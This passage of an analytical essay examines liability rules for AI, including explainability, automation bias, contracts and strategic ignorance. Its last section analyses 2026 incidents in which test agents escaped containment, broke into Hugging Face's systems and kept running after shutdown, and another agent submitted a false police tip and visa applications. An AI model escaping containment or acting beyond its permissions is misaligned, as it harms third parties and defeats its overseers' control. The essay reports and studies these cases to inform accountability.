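chance of wrongly rejecting a correct diagnosis = (1 − *k*) × (1 − *pE*).

Independent assessment then lowers the doctor's expected liability if

*k* > (1 − *pE*) / [(1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*].

For a system that is right 70% of the time, checking is worthwhile only if the doctor's diligence is above about 0.81 when explainability is 0.5, but this threshold falls to 0.5 when explainability is complete. Better explanations therefore make checking worthwhile for less diligent doctors.

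### Who benefits from an explanation?

The same rule gives manufacturers a reason to explain their systems that has little to do with safety. Wei and colleagues argue that once a system is accurate enough for certification, explainability matters more to the manufacturer than further accuracy because it transfers responsibility to the doctor. Liability returns to the manufacturer mainly if an explanation misrepresents how the system reached its conclusion. If a system that normally provides explanations fails to provide one, they leave the responsibility with the doctor, who should recognise the malfunction.

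Doctors and hospitals have the opposite incentive. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, a doctor has diligence of 0.8, and every wrong decision causes the same harm, *L*. With an Oracle, the doctor always agrees and is wrong in 30% of cases. If the doctor bears half the liability, the doctor's expected cost is 0.15*L*. With a fully explainable Colleague, the doctor assesses each diagnosis and is wrong in only 17.4% of cases, but bears all the liability, so the expected cost is 0.174*L*. The doctor is therefore better off with the Oracle, even though the Colleague is much safer for patients.

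This doctor would prefer the Colleague if their share of liability when using the Oracle were above 58%. Lawmakers could therefore reduce the incentive to choose opaque systems by protecting professionals less when they rely on systems they cannot question. This would apply the control rule to hospitals, since they decide what to buy. It would be harsher on an employed doctor or nurse, who may have had no say in the purchase.

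The law can also limit what a vendor gains by explaining a failure. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a mistake by the hospital or the nurse does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient. The vendor could still use an explanation to argue about how the companies should divide the cost.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Shifting liability to the person who received an explanation is fair only if the explanation makes the error easier to find. Wei and colleagues assume that it does, and they choose their formulas for simplicity without fitting them to data. Their formula for catching errors multiplies diligence, accuracy and explainability, so it implies that nobody could catch an error in a completely unexplained system, however obvious the error was. It also implies that errors become easier to catch as the system becomes more accurate, but people may become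 less alert when errors are rare.

Even under the formula, higher accuracy can discourage checking. If explainability stays at 0.5 while accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, the diligence a doctor needs rises from 0.81 to about 0.95. The model also leaves out the time checking takes, which matters for a nurse with a full waiting room.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. In the study, 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Some worked without AI, while others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw only a diagnosis.

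However, the explanations do not seem to have helped by exposing errors. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning followed its advice about 30% of the time, and those who saw only a diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time. Radiologists therefore usually rejected wrong advice even without an explanation, which the formula rules out. Those who saw the list adopted a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. These rates are imprecise because each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses. They also count any answer that differed from the AI's as a rejection, even if the radiologist had not noticed a particular mistake.

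Other experiments found much greater deference. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and very experienced ones 46%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the study measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often real products mislead them.

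Explanations do not reliably correct automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased answers sharply reduced the benefit doctors got from AI, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it.

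Whether people catch an AI's mistakes may depend more on how much work checking takes than on whether they get an explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A triage nurse can check an AI assistant's ranking properly only by reassessing the patient, which is nearly as much work as ranking the patient without the assistant. An explanation that listed the patient's symptoms would save little of that work, but it could make the nurse look more responsible for a mistake.

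### When users trust the system too much

Automation bias also changes which liability rule works best. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a manufacturer that chooses an AI's accuracy and a user who decides how much effort to put into their own judgement. Unlike in De Chiara and colleagues' main model, users notice improvements in accuracy, though they may misjudge them. If users judge accuracy correctly, making them fully liable is best for society, because they then take the right amount of care and pay the manufacturer for the right amount of accuracy.

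Users who overestimate an AI's accuracy take too little care even when they are fully liable. A user who thinks the AI is wrong 5% of the time, when it is wrong 10% of the time, acts as if the expected harm were half what it is. This bias can have a particularly large effect with very reliable systems, because a small overestimate of their accuracy can make users overlook most of the remaining risk.

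The bias also distorts how much the manufacturer invests in accuracy. Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but users believe it has risen from 90% to 95%. They will pay for only half the improvement, so the manufacturer invests too little. If users instead exaggerate improvements, the manufacturer invests too much, because it can charge for benefits that do not exist.

Making the manufacturer share liability for harm with users can help, but not always. If the manufacturer was investing too much in accuracy, sharing liability reduces the excess. Users may then take more care because the system is less accurate, but they also have less reason to be careful because they bear less of the harm. If the manufacturer was investing too little, the effect on accuracy is uncertain. Liability gives it a direct reason to improve the system, but a more accurate system makes users less careful, so more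 of its errors cause harm. Obidzinski and Oytana therefore identify when sharing liability is better, but do not recommend a particular split.

Manufacturer liability can also slow adoption. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) gives an example with two AI systems, in which people pay less attention when using the more autonomous one. That system is still better for society, with a total cost of 39, compared with 41 for the other system and 50 for no AI. A manufacturer that is not liable prefers to sell the less autonomous system. Strict liability makes the more autonomous system more profitable, but the manufacturer then earns most by charging a price that a quarter of potential users refuse to pay.

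### Contracts and indemnities

Companies can also divide liability by contract, for example through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material generated by its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can encourage adoption and commit the developer to preventing infringements, since it will pay for them.

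Contracts between well-informed companies that can afford to pay can undo much of what a liability rule does. If the hospital is liable, it can demand an indemnity from the vendor. If the vendor is liable, it can raise its price or require the hospital to reimburse it. But hidden effort is as much of a problem for contracts as for courts. If the vendor fully indemnifies the hospital, the vendor has a reason to improve the assistant, but the hospital loses much of its reason to check the rankings. An indemnity that applies only if nurses checked the rankings requires proof that they did.

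Negotiated prices may not reward safety enough either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, which bear the costs of accidents. A safer model is worth more to the firms, so the provider can charge more for it. But each firm bargains separately and keeps part of the benefit, so the provider may invest less in safety than the firms would collectively pay for. When the provider does more safety work, the firms do less of their own, but the total does not fall.

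Tsoy finds similar results if the provider is liable for accidents, because it can pass on the cost through higher fees. A minimum safety standard could raise investment more directly, although a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy models routine errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that regulators can enforce the standard perfectly.

A contract between provider and deployer does less for people outside it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the contract can allocate losses between the two companies but not to the person harmed. The companies bargain over what they expect to pay, which may be much less than the harm. If a fault causes €500,000 of harm but victims recover only €100,000, the companies will not spend €160,000 to correct it, however well they cooperate. The same source adds that the person who approves the final step can be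 left exposed to liability, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

The EU directive stops a manufacturer from limiting by contract what it owes a victim, so the triage patient could still claim from the vendor. But if national law allowed it, a contract clause could make the hospital reimburse the vendor, which could weaken the vendor's incentive to improve its product. A clause requiring the vendor to reimburse the hospital would be worth little if the vendor could not pay.

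The stronger party can also set terms that keep the price of a safer product high and limit its own responsibility. De Chiara and colleagues note that some developers publish disclaimers that say their models are imperfect and urge users to verify the output, which may relieve the developers of some legal responsibility. A large hospital group could refuse such terms and demand test results, a trial on its own notes and an indemnity. A small clinic would probably have to accept the terms or do without the product, even if its staff had no practical way to verify the model's output.

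## Where liability has depended on knowledge, have people avoided knowing?

The economic models predict that companies will avoid information if having it makes them liable or helps victims prove their claims. There is little direct evidence about AI developers, but other industries have worked under comparable rules for decades.

Strategic ignorance is hard to prove, because a company that avoids information for legal reasons looks much like one that is busy, careless or saving money. The best evidence would come from comparing similar companies under different rules, but such comparisons are rarely available.

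| Setting | What liability depended on | What people did | Evidence that this was strategic ignorance | Closest AI parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online services | Editorial control, or knowledge of a post | One service moderated and faced liability, while another did not and escaped | Weak: court rulings and predictions | A company that hosts other people's models |
| Patents | Infringement, with higher damages for knowing about the patent | Many companies told engineers not to read patents | Fairly strong: surveys and lawyers' advice | A developer that bans a type of test |
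| Chemicals | Proof that the chemical caused the illness | Companies sold many chemicals without published basic tests | Moderate: large gaps in the data, but several possible causes | A developer that never tests for a danger |
| Corporate crime | An employee's offence, whatever managers knew | Theory predicts too little monitoring | Weak: mainly theory | A developer that monitors its own AI agents |
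| Laboratory games | No legal liability | About 40% of people declined free information | Strong for individuals, weak for companies | An employee deciding whether to investigate |

### The service that moderated and the service that did not

In the early 1990s, American companies such as CompuServe and Prodigy ran online services where subscribers could read and post messages. When somebody posted a defamatory statement, courts had to decide whether the service was more like a newspaper or a bookshop. A newspaper is a publisher and can be liable for a libel even if it did not know about it, while a bookshop is a distributor and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know.

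*Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) concerned Rumorville, an electronic newsletter on a CompuServe forum. An independent company managed the forum, and CompuServe had no opportunity to review the newsletter before subscribers could read it. According to the Digital Media Law Project, a federal court in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor and dismissed all the claims.

Prodigy did more to supervise its users. It used software to screen messages for offensive language, published guidelines and appointed "Board Leaders" who could delete posts. It also advertised itself as a family service and compared itself to a newspaper. When a user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, the firm sued Prodigy for libel. Prodigy argued that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that Prodigy was a publisher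 because it had chosen to exercise editorial control.

Prodigy therefore faced liability after looking at its users' messages, while CompuServe, which did not look at them, escaped liability. But the two courts applied different rules. CompuServe benefited from something close to the should-have-known rule. Prodigy was responsible whether or not it knew about the post, because the judge thought moderating gave it control.

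A control rule can therefore discourage inspection too, if inspecting gives a company control. A developer that trains its own model doesn't face this problem, because it has control whether or not it examines the weights. A website that hosts other people's models is more like Prodigy. If courts treated screening those models for flaws as control, the website would be safer from liability if it didn't screen them.

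The judge considered the fear that services would respond by giving up control of their bulletin boards. He replied that this fear assumed customers would not pay for the extra control and the liability that came with it. Prodigy had presumably moderated its boards because it expected families to want that. Nobody could find out whether he was right, because Congress changed the law less than nine months later.

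### Immunity whether or not you look

Section 230, passed in 1996, says that an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. According to the official report on the law, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), one of the law's purposes was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*, the ruling against Prodigy. Christopher Cox, one of the law's sponsors, called that ruling "backward" because he wanted services to do everything possible to help parents control what their children saw.

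Congress had not said explicitly whether a service could still be liable as a distributor once somebody had told it about a defamatory post. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered that question in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An unknown person had posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing, and told buyers to call the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing, and within days he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes.

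The court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran's complaints, partly because it thought that services liable for posts they knew about would probably stop trying to investigate or screen messages. Any such effort would bring more defamatory posts to the services' notice and create "a stronger basis for liability". The court also expected services to delete whatever anybody complained about, since they could be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down.

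The judges offered no data for these predictions. The immunity they recognized also went further than the problem required. It gave AOL no reason to avoid learning about the posts, but also no legal reason to act on them, and Zeran could not recover damages from the company best placed to stop them. A similar immunity for AI developers would remove the legal risk of inspecting a model, but would leave customers and reputation as the only incentives to inspect it.

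### Europe's knowledge-based exemption

The European Union instead adopted a conditional exemption in 2000. Its e-commerce rules protected a host from liability for users' illegal content if the host did not know about the content, or if it removed the content quickly after finding out. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* contrasts this knowledge standard with Section 230. For damages claims, a host could also lose the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. The exemption therefore depended mostly on what the host actually knew, and to a small extent on what it should have known.

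A host could also lose protection by being too active. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the CJEU held that helping sellers present or promote their offers could give a marketplace an "active role", and with it knowledge of, or control over, those offers. This raised the possibility that a service would lose its exemption by voluntarily searching for illegal content.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) keeps the knowledge-based exemption but addresses that worry in Article 7. The text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 7 DSA*, says that services do not lose the exemption "solely because" they search for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and diligently. The article protects the search but not the service's response to what it finds. A host that discovers illegal content then knows about it, and must remove it quickly to keep the exemption. (Under the GDPR, the *Russmedia*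 ruling can require a marketplace to look even before it publishes.)

European experience before Article 7 counts against the Fourth Circuit's prediction. By 2020, after two decades under the knowledge-based rule, the largest platforms in Europe were searching extensively for illegal content, using moderators, keyword trackers, filters that recognised known illegal images, and machine-learning classifiers. Few services seem to have avoided complaints by giving users no way to report content. In a public consultation, only two of about 60 online companies, both small, had no reporting system.

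These companies chose to respond to the consultation, so they may not be typical. Many of the largest platforms are American and developed their moderation systems under Section 230's protection. Platforms also faced pressure from advertisers, some of whom had withdrawn over harmful content. Platforms might have searched even more under a different rule, but knowledge-based liability did not stop them from searching. It also may not stop AI developers whose customers care about the results.

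### Patents that engineers do not read

American patent law provides better evidence of deliberate ignorance. A company can infringe a patent without knowing about it, even if its own engineers came up with the invention independently. But a court can award up to three times the normal damages if the infringement was wilful, and knowledge of the patent is an important part of proving wilfulness. Control determines who is liable, and knowledge can greatly increase the amount they owe. Fines under the GDPR combine control and knowledge in a similar way.

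Lemley (2008), a Stanford law professor who also practised as a lawyer, reports in *Ignoring Patents* that companies and their lawyers tell engineers not to read patents when starting research, because doing so could make the company a wilful infringer. He cites a 2003 survey in which 53% of intellectual property managers disagreed that their company always searched for patents before starting research or product development.

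In a later survey of researchers by Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, 37% of those in electronics and software said they had been instructed not to read patents, according to Stanford Law School. Worries about wilful infringement were less common in fields such as biotechnology and chemistry.

The 37% figure is the strongest evidence here, because it is hard to see why a company would forbid its staff to read public documents except to avoid knowing what they contain. The 53% figure is weaker evidence, since a company may skip a patent search because it would take too long. The United States issued more than 2.5 million patents in the 20 years before Lemley wrote, and a single computer product can contain thousands of patented components.

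Some of the other behaviour Lemley describes is not strategic ignorance. University researchers often never learn about relevant patents, and scientists generally get little of their knowledge from patents. Companies also ignore patents they know about. Many disregard the first warning letter, and technology companies that are sued generally keep selling the product until they lose. Abolishing the higher damages would therefore probably lead engineers to read more patents, but not to check every product for infringement.

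Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of knowledge as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness, but they have disagreed about what a policy of not reading patents proves. *Willful Blindness*, a guide by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, describes *Motiva v. HTC*, a 2019 case in Texas. The judge refused to dismiss a claim of wilful infringement because Motiva alleged that HTC told employees not to review other companies' patents. But Kluwer Patent Blog's *Willful Blindness and Enhanced Damages* (2020) describes a claim against Motorola that the same court dismissed. Even if Motorola had such a policy, nothing suggested it believed there was a high probability that it was infringing.

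The Motorola ruling shows why a general policy of ignorance can protect a company from liability better than avoiding a specific fact. An engineer who starts reading a patent, suspects a problem and stops has plainly avoided the answer, but a company that bans all patent reading in advance may never suspect a particular problem. Similarly, an AI developer that cancelled a test after a worrying first result would look wilfully blind, while one that had never allowed that type of test might not.

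The comparison with AI has limits. Patents are public, so the owner can read them and tell a company that it is infringing, whereas people outside a developer usually cannot examine a closed model. The consequences of ignorance also differ. Lemley doubts that every manufacturer should find and license every relevant patent before building anything, because this would hold up research and production. Ignoring a patent may cost its owner money, but ignoring a flaw in a triage assistant can lead to a patient's death.

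### Tests that chemical companies did not run

Chemical safety is a closer parallel, because the missing information concerns physical harm and the manufacturer is usually best placed to produce it. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that the law rewarded manufacturers for not testing. People who believe that a chemical made them ill must prove that it can cause their illness, and their claims generally fail if nobody has done the scientific studies. A manufacturer that does those studies risks creating evidence that could be used against it in court.

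The problem Wagner describes can arise without an actual-knowledge rule. It can arise even under strict liability if the victim has to prove causation, as it did with the opaque developer in the invented example.

The published data had large gaps. In 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked for six basic types of test data on nearly 3,000 chemicals that the country made or imported in large volumes. It found all six for only 7% of the chemicals and none for 43%.

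However, these figures cannot show how much of the gap was due to liability. Companies had done some studies but not published them. Even without fear of lawsuits, companies might not have tested, because tests were expensive, competitors selling the same chemical could benefit from the results, and American law rarely required companies to test chemicals already on the market. The EPA generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it before it could demand tests, which was difficult without data.

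Later programmes show that regulators can fill such gaps directly. After the EPA published its figures, it persuaded companies to provide data on more than 2,000 chemicals under the threat of compulsory testing. The EU went further with its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007. Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and provide safety information, with stricter requirements for larger quantities. They had registered more than 20,000 substances by the last main deadline in 2018, although official checks have often found important data missing.

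A testing mandate like this is easier to write for chemicals than for AI. Laboratories have standard methods for testing whether a substance irritates the skin or causes mutations. No equivalent set of tests would reveal every dangerous behaviour in a language model. A regulator could require a triage vendor to test its system on short notes, but only if somebody had already realised that length might matter.

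### Companies that police their own staff

Wagner's problem has a counterpart inside companies. In the United States, a company can be criminally liable for offences that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if its managers knew nothing about them. Jennifer Arlen showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that this rule can discourage a company from monitoring its staff. Monitoring deters offences, which reduces the company's liability, but it also uncovers offences that the authorities would otherwise have missed, and the company then has to pay for them.

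Suppose a company's employees commit ten offences a year, and the authorities detect one and fine the company €1 million for each offence they detect. Monitoring would reduce the offences to four, but the authorities would detect two of them from the company's records. The company would pay €2 million in fines instead of €1 million, plus the cost of monitoring, so it is better off not monitoring, even though its employees then commit six more offences.

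Arlen and Reinier Kraakman's solution, in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), was to keep companies liable for their employees' offences but fine them much less if they monitor their staff, report what they find and cooperate with investigators. If the company in the example reported all four offences and paid €200,000 for each, its fines would total €800,000, so monitoring would be worthwhile if it cost less than €200,000. A 50% discount would not be enough, because four fines of €500,000 would total €2 million. Since 1991, American sentencing guidelines have reduced fines for companies that have effective compliance programmes and for those that report offences.

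Arlen shows that strict liability can discourage monitoring, but not how often it does. Companies also monitor employees for their own reasons, such as catching those who steal from them. Arlen's argument applies well to a developer that runs AI agents internally, because the developer may be the only party able to discover that an agent has broken into someone else's system. But an AI agent does not fear prosecution as an employee does, so monitoring it prevents harm mainly if the developer uses the findings to stop or retrain it.

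### Hidden consequences in the laboratory

Experiments can show more clearly that people avoid information on purpose, because researchers control what participants know and how easily they can find out more. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang ran the best-known one, published as *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In the basic version, participants could take $6 and give a stranger $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. Of 19 participants, 14 (74%) chose the equal split.

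In another version, participants still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves but did not know how their choice would affect the stranger. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, taking $6 was better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 14 of the 32 (44%) did not. Of the 16 participants for whom the stranger's payments were the same as in the basic version, only six (38%) chose the equal division.

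The groups were small, but later studies found a similar pattern. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 studies with more than 6,500 participants. On average, 40% chose not to learn how their decisions would affect someone else. People were 15.6 percentage points less likely to be generous when they could remain ignorant than when the researchers told them the consequences.

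Some people who declined the information may not have bothered to click, rather than wanting an excuse. The meta-analysis also found that people who chose to learn were about seven points more generous than those who received the information automatically, which suggests that people who are already generous are more likely to look.

Nobody in these games could be sued, and an observer usually could not tell who had chosen not to know. Some participants still avoided the information, perhaps to feel better about taking more money. Changing the liability rule would therefore not remove every reason for ignorance inside an AI company. An engineer who wants to finish a product on time might prefer not to investigate a strange result, even if the company would be liable either way. Still, more than half of the participants chose to look, although looking could not earn them more money and might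 persuade them to give up a dollar.

### When liability leads to more safety research

Some evidence points in the opposite direction, and suggests that the threat of liability makes companies learn more about safety. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, review the few large statistical studies of liability and innovation. They begin with a simple model of a company deciding how hard to work on a new technology. Let *b* be the expected profit from a technology before liability, *r* the probability that it injures somebody, and *H* the expected cost of liability after an injury. The company's best chance of successfully developing the new technology is

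*x* = (*b*<sub>new</sub> − *b*<sub>old</sub>) + (*r*<sub>old</sub> − *r*<sub>new</sub>)*H*.

A higher *H* makes the company try harder if the new technology is safer than the old one, and less hard if it is more dangerous. For example, suppose the new technology would earn 0.1 more than the old one and reduce the probability of injury from 0.3 to 0.1. Doubling *H* from 0.25 to 0.5 then raises *x* from 15% to 20%. If the new technology instead increased the probability of injury from 0.1 to 0.3, the same change would reduce *x* from 5% to zero.

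Viscusi and Moore (1993), one of the studies in the review, looked at large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. When expected liability insurance costs were low or moderate, companies with higher costs spent more on research and development. The relationship became negative only when the costs were very high. This pattern held mainly for research on products, not manufacturing processes, which suggests that companies were trying to design safer products.

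Galasso and Luo studied doctors, whose malpractice liability generally depends on negligence. Between 1985 and 2005, some American states limited the damages patients could receive for harms such as pain and suffering. These limits were associated with a 15% fall in medical device patents, with the largest falls in the fields where doctors were most likely to be sued. Patents probably fell because doctors who faced less liability had less need for devices that would help them avoid mistakes.

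This seriously challenges the idea that liability leads people to avoid knowing, because such devices include monitoring and diagnostic equipment. Doctors who feared lawsuits apparently wanted to know more about their patients. The should-have-known rule is meant to have this effect, since a doctor who misses an obvious danger usually cannot escape liability by saying that they did not look. However, the number of patents is only an indirect measure of safety, and the limits did not seem to affect the most valuable patents.

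Research on safer products is different from research that might reveal a danger in a product already on sale. A company could develop a better implant and still avoid a long-term study of the old one. Patents and research budgets do not show how often companies avoid studying the dangers of existing products.

Liability can also drive away suppliers that have little to gain from a product. Vitek, an American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Its sales for these implants had brought in only a few thousand dollars. Many suppliers left the market. Galasso and Luo found that patents for other implants then fell substantially compared with patents for medical technologies whose suppliers had not faced the same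 threat.

Congress responded in 1998 by protecting suppliers of implant materials, as long as they took no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants. The law helped keep materials available, but it also gave suppliers a reason not to help test implants. Legislators could create the same problem if they protected the developer of a general-purpose model only when it took no part in its customers' safety tests. The developer in the triage case would then have a good reason to refuse the vendor's request for help testing short notes.

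### What the evidence cannot show about AI developers

In the patent cases and the laboratory games, the information already existed and people only had to look at it. A developer that wants to understand why its model behaves as it does may have to invent a new method first, and the method may fail. Doing little interpretability research is therefore much weaker evidence of strategic ignorance than an instruction not to read patents. These cases also cannot show how much more research a change in the law would produce.

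AI developers have stronger commercial reasons to test their products than electronics companies have to read patents. A model that makes fewer mistakes is easier to sell, and testing often helps engineers correct mistakes, so strategic ignorance at an AI company would probably be more selective. The company might test its model thoroughly on medical exam questions but avoid testing how it treats patients when the nurse is in a hurry, or its staff might discuss a worrying result without writing it down. Researchers would miss this if their surveys asked only whether a company tests its products.

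The older cases also cannot show how developers will respond to the combination of rules they now face. The EU's new product liability rules are only just taking effect, and the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Researchers will eventually be able to compare what companies did before and after these changes, but there are few leading developers, and their methods change quickly for other reasons. Researchers would also need records of the tests that companies considered and decided not to run, and a company trying to avoid knowing about problems would be unlikely to keep such records.

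## Who should answer when a developer had control but did not look?

Two incidents in 2026 show how each rule would treat a developer that did not notice what its own AI agents were doing. Both happened during internal testing, so no vendor, hospital or nurse could share the responsibility. The developer had trained the model, designed the test, run it and kept the logs.

### Two late discoveries

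In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to its technical report, it had tried to isolate the test environment from the internet and had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI calls their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the intrusion as the most severe activity of this kind that OpenAI has identified from its models, and attributes it mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

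The attack ended on 13 July. OpenAI took a week to realise its own agent was responsible, according to a news report relayed by Stimson (2026) in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

However, OpenAI had received several warnings. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff decided the test did not need to stop. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) adds that a more serious alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests two days later, and the attack began within days. The company now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

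Anthropic's agents did less damage, but the company took longer to notice. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on random web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form as if it were a possible witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

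The tip went to spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until the company found it in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic also found 20 visa applications on a US government website, one from May and 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that the government never processed them because the agent had left some fields blank.

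### How the four rules apply

| Rule | OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic and the false tip |
|---|---|---|
| **Control rule** | Responsible | Responsible |
| **Access rule** | Responsible | Responsible |
| **Should-have-known rule** | Probably responsible, because of the earlier alerts | Probably responsible, because an agent doing tasks on web pages is likely to submit forms |
| **Actual-knowledge rule** | Not responsible, unless knowing about the earlier escapes is enough | Not responsible |

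The control rule depends on who makes the decisions, and OpenAI decided which safeguards to use and whether the tests should continue. It was therefore in control under the rule, even though its agents were doing things that nobody at the company wanted. The same reasoning applies to the lawsuit California has since filed against OpenAI, in which the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

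In NTB's *Reuters*, a Norwegian summary of the news agency's story, the intelligence specialist Marley Smith asks whether OpenAI had left the agent unsupervised or had been watching it without knowing how to stop it. Smith considers the two equally dangerous. OpenAI would be responsible in either case under the control rule, but under the actual-knowledge rule a company would be worse off for having watched.

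The access rule gives the same result as the control rule here, because a developer testing its own model has both access and control. But if access depended on having records, Anthropic would have been safer from blame without the logs that revealed the false tip.

Under the should-have-known rule, a court would have to decide what a careful company would have done before anyone knew how the tests would end. OpenAI could argue that the alert on 27 June looked minor at the time. That argument is much weaker for resuming the tests on 7 July, when OpenAI already knew that agents had compromised one of its internal systems.

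Anthropic's case depends on how soon a careful company would have checked its logs. If reviewing them every three months were reasonable, Anthropic could say that it found the tip in time. It could not defend its instructions this way, because anyone reading them before the test could have noticed that they allowed form submissions.

The actual-knowledge rule clearly protects Anthropic, which knew nothing about the tip for ten weeks. Whether it protects OpenAI depends on how specific the knowledge had to be. OpenAI knew that its agents had reached the internet without permission, but not that they were attacking Hugging Face. The philosophers who disagree about John and the treadmill would disagree about OpenAI for the same reason.

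Even this rule would make OpenAI responsible for harm its models caused after it confirmed their involvement on 20 July. According to Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July but found one version still running on 29 July.

### "Rogue" agents and management decisions

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that the incident involved "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards". In their view, investigators who start by asking why the model misbehaved risk helping the company present the attack as new and unforeseeable. They recommend starting with managers' decisions, such as loosening the rules for certain tests and resuming those tests after an alert.

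The choice of words has little effect under the control rule, which applies whether or not the company could have predicted the attack, but it could influence the outcome under the should-have-known rule. A jury that thinks of the agents as escaped criminals may see OpenAI as another victim, while one that thinks of a badly run laboratory may ask why nobody stopped the tests.

Nguyen and colleagues are right that the dates of the alerts are better evidence of negligence than a theory about the model's motives. They also make the stronger claim that there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. But OpenAI found a version running nine days after confirming its models' involvement, which suggests that stopping them was not simple, although poor organisation could also explain it.

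Studying the model's behaviour can also strengthen the case against its developer. Sabin reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. In some cases, models had received rewards after getting around a problem by unintended methods. That finding connects the agents' behaviour to a decision the company made during training, which managers' emails alone could not have shown.

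### Disclosing what a company already knows

After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to disclose any known "rogue AI" incidents immediately and help affected organisations repair the damage. Kahn describes this as the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI companies, because its earlier measures had been voluntary.

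The word "known" limits the order to what a company has already found, and the AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents have the same limit. A developer that searches its old logs may discover incidents that it then has to disclose, repair and defend in court, whereas it has nothing to disclose if it leaves the logs alone. Polinsky and Shavell's model of product testing predicts that a disclosure duty of this kind will lead some companies to investigate less.

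An order limited to known incidents probably does least to encourage developers to search for incidents that victims wouldn't notice themselves. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, so OpenAI would have gained little by staying ignorant and could have limited the damage by finding out sooner. But the Philadelphia police had a false tip in a spam folder and no reason to look for it. If Anthropic had not searched its logs, that incident might never have become public.

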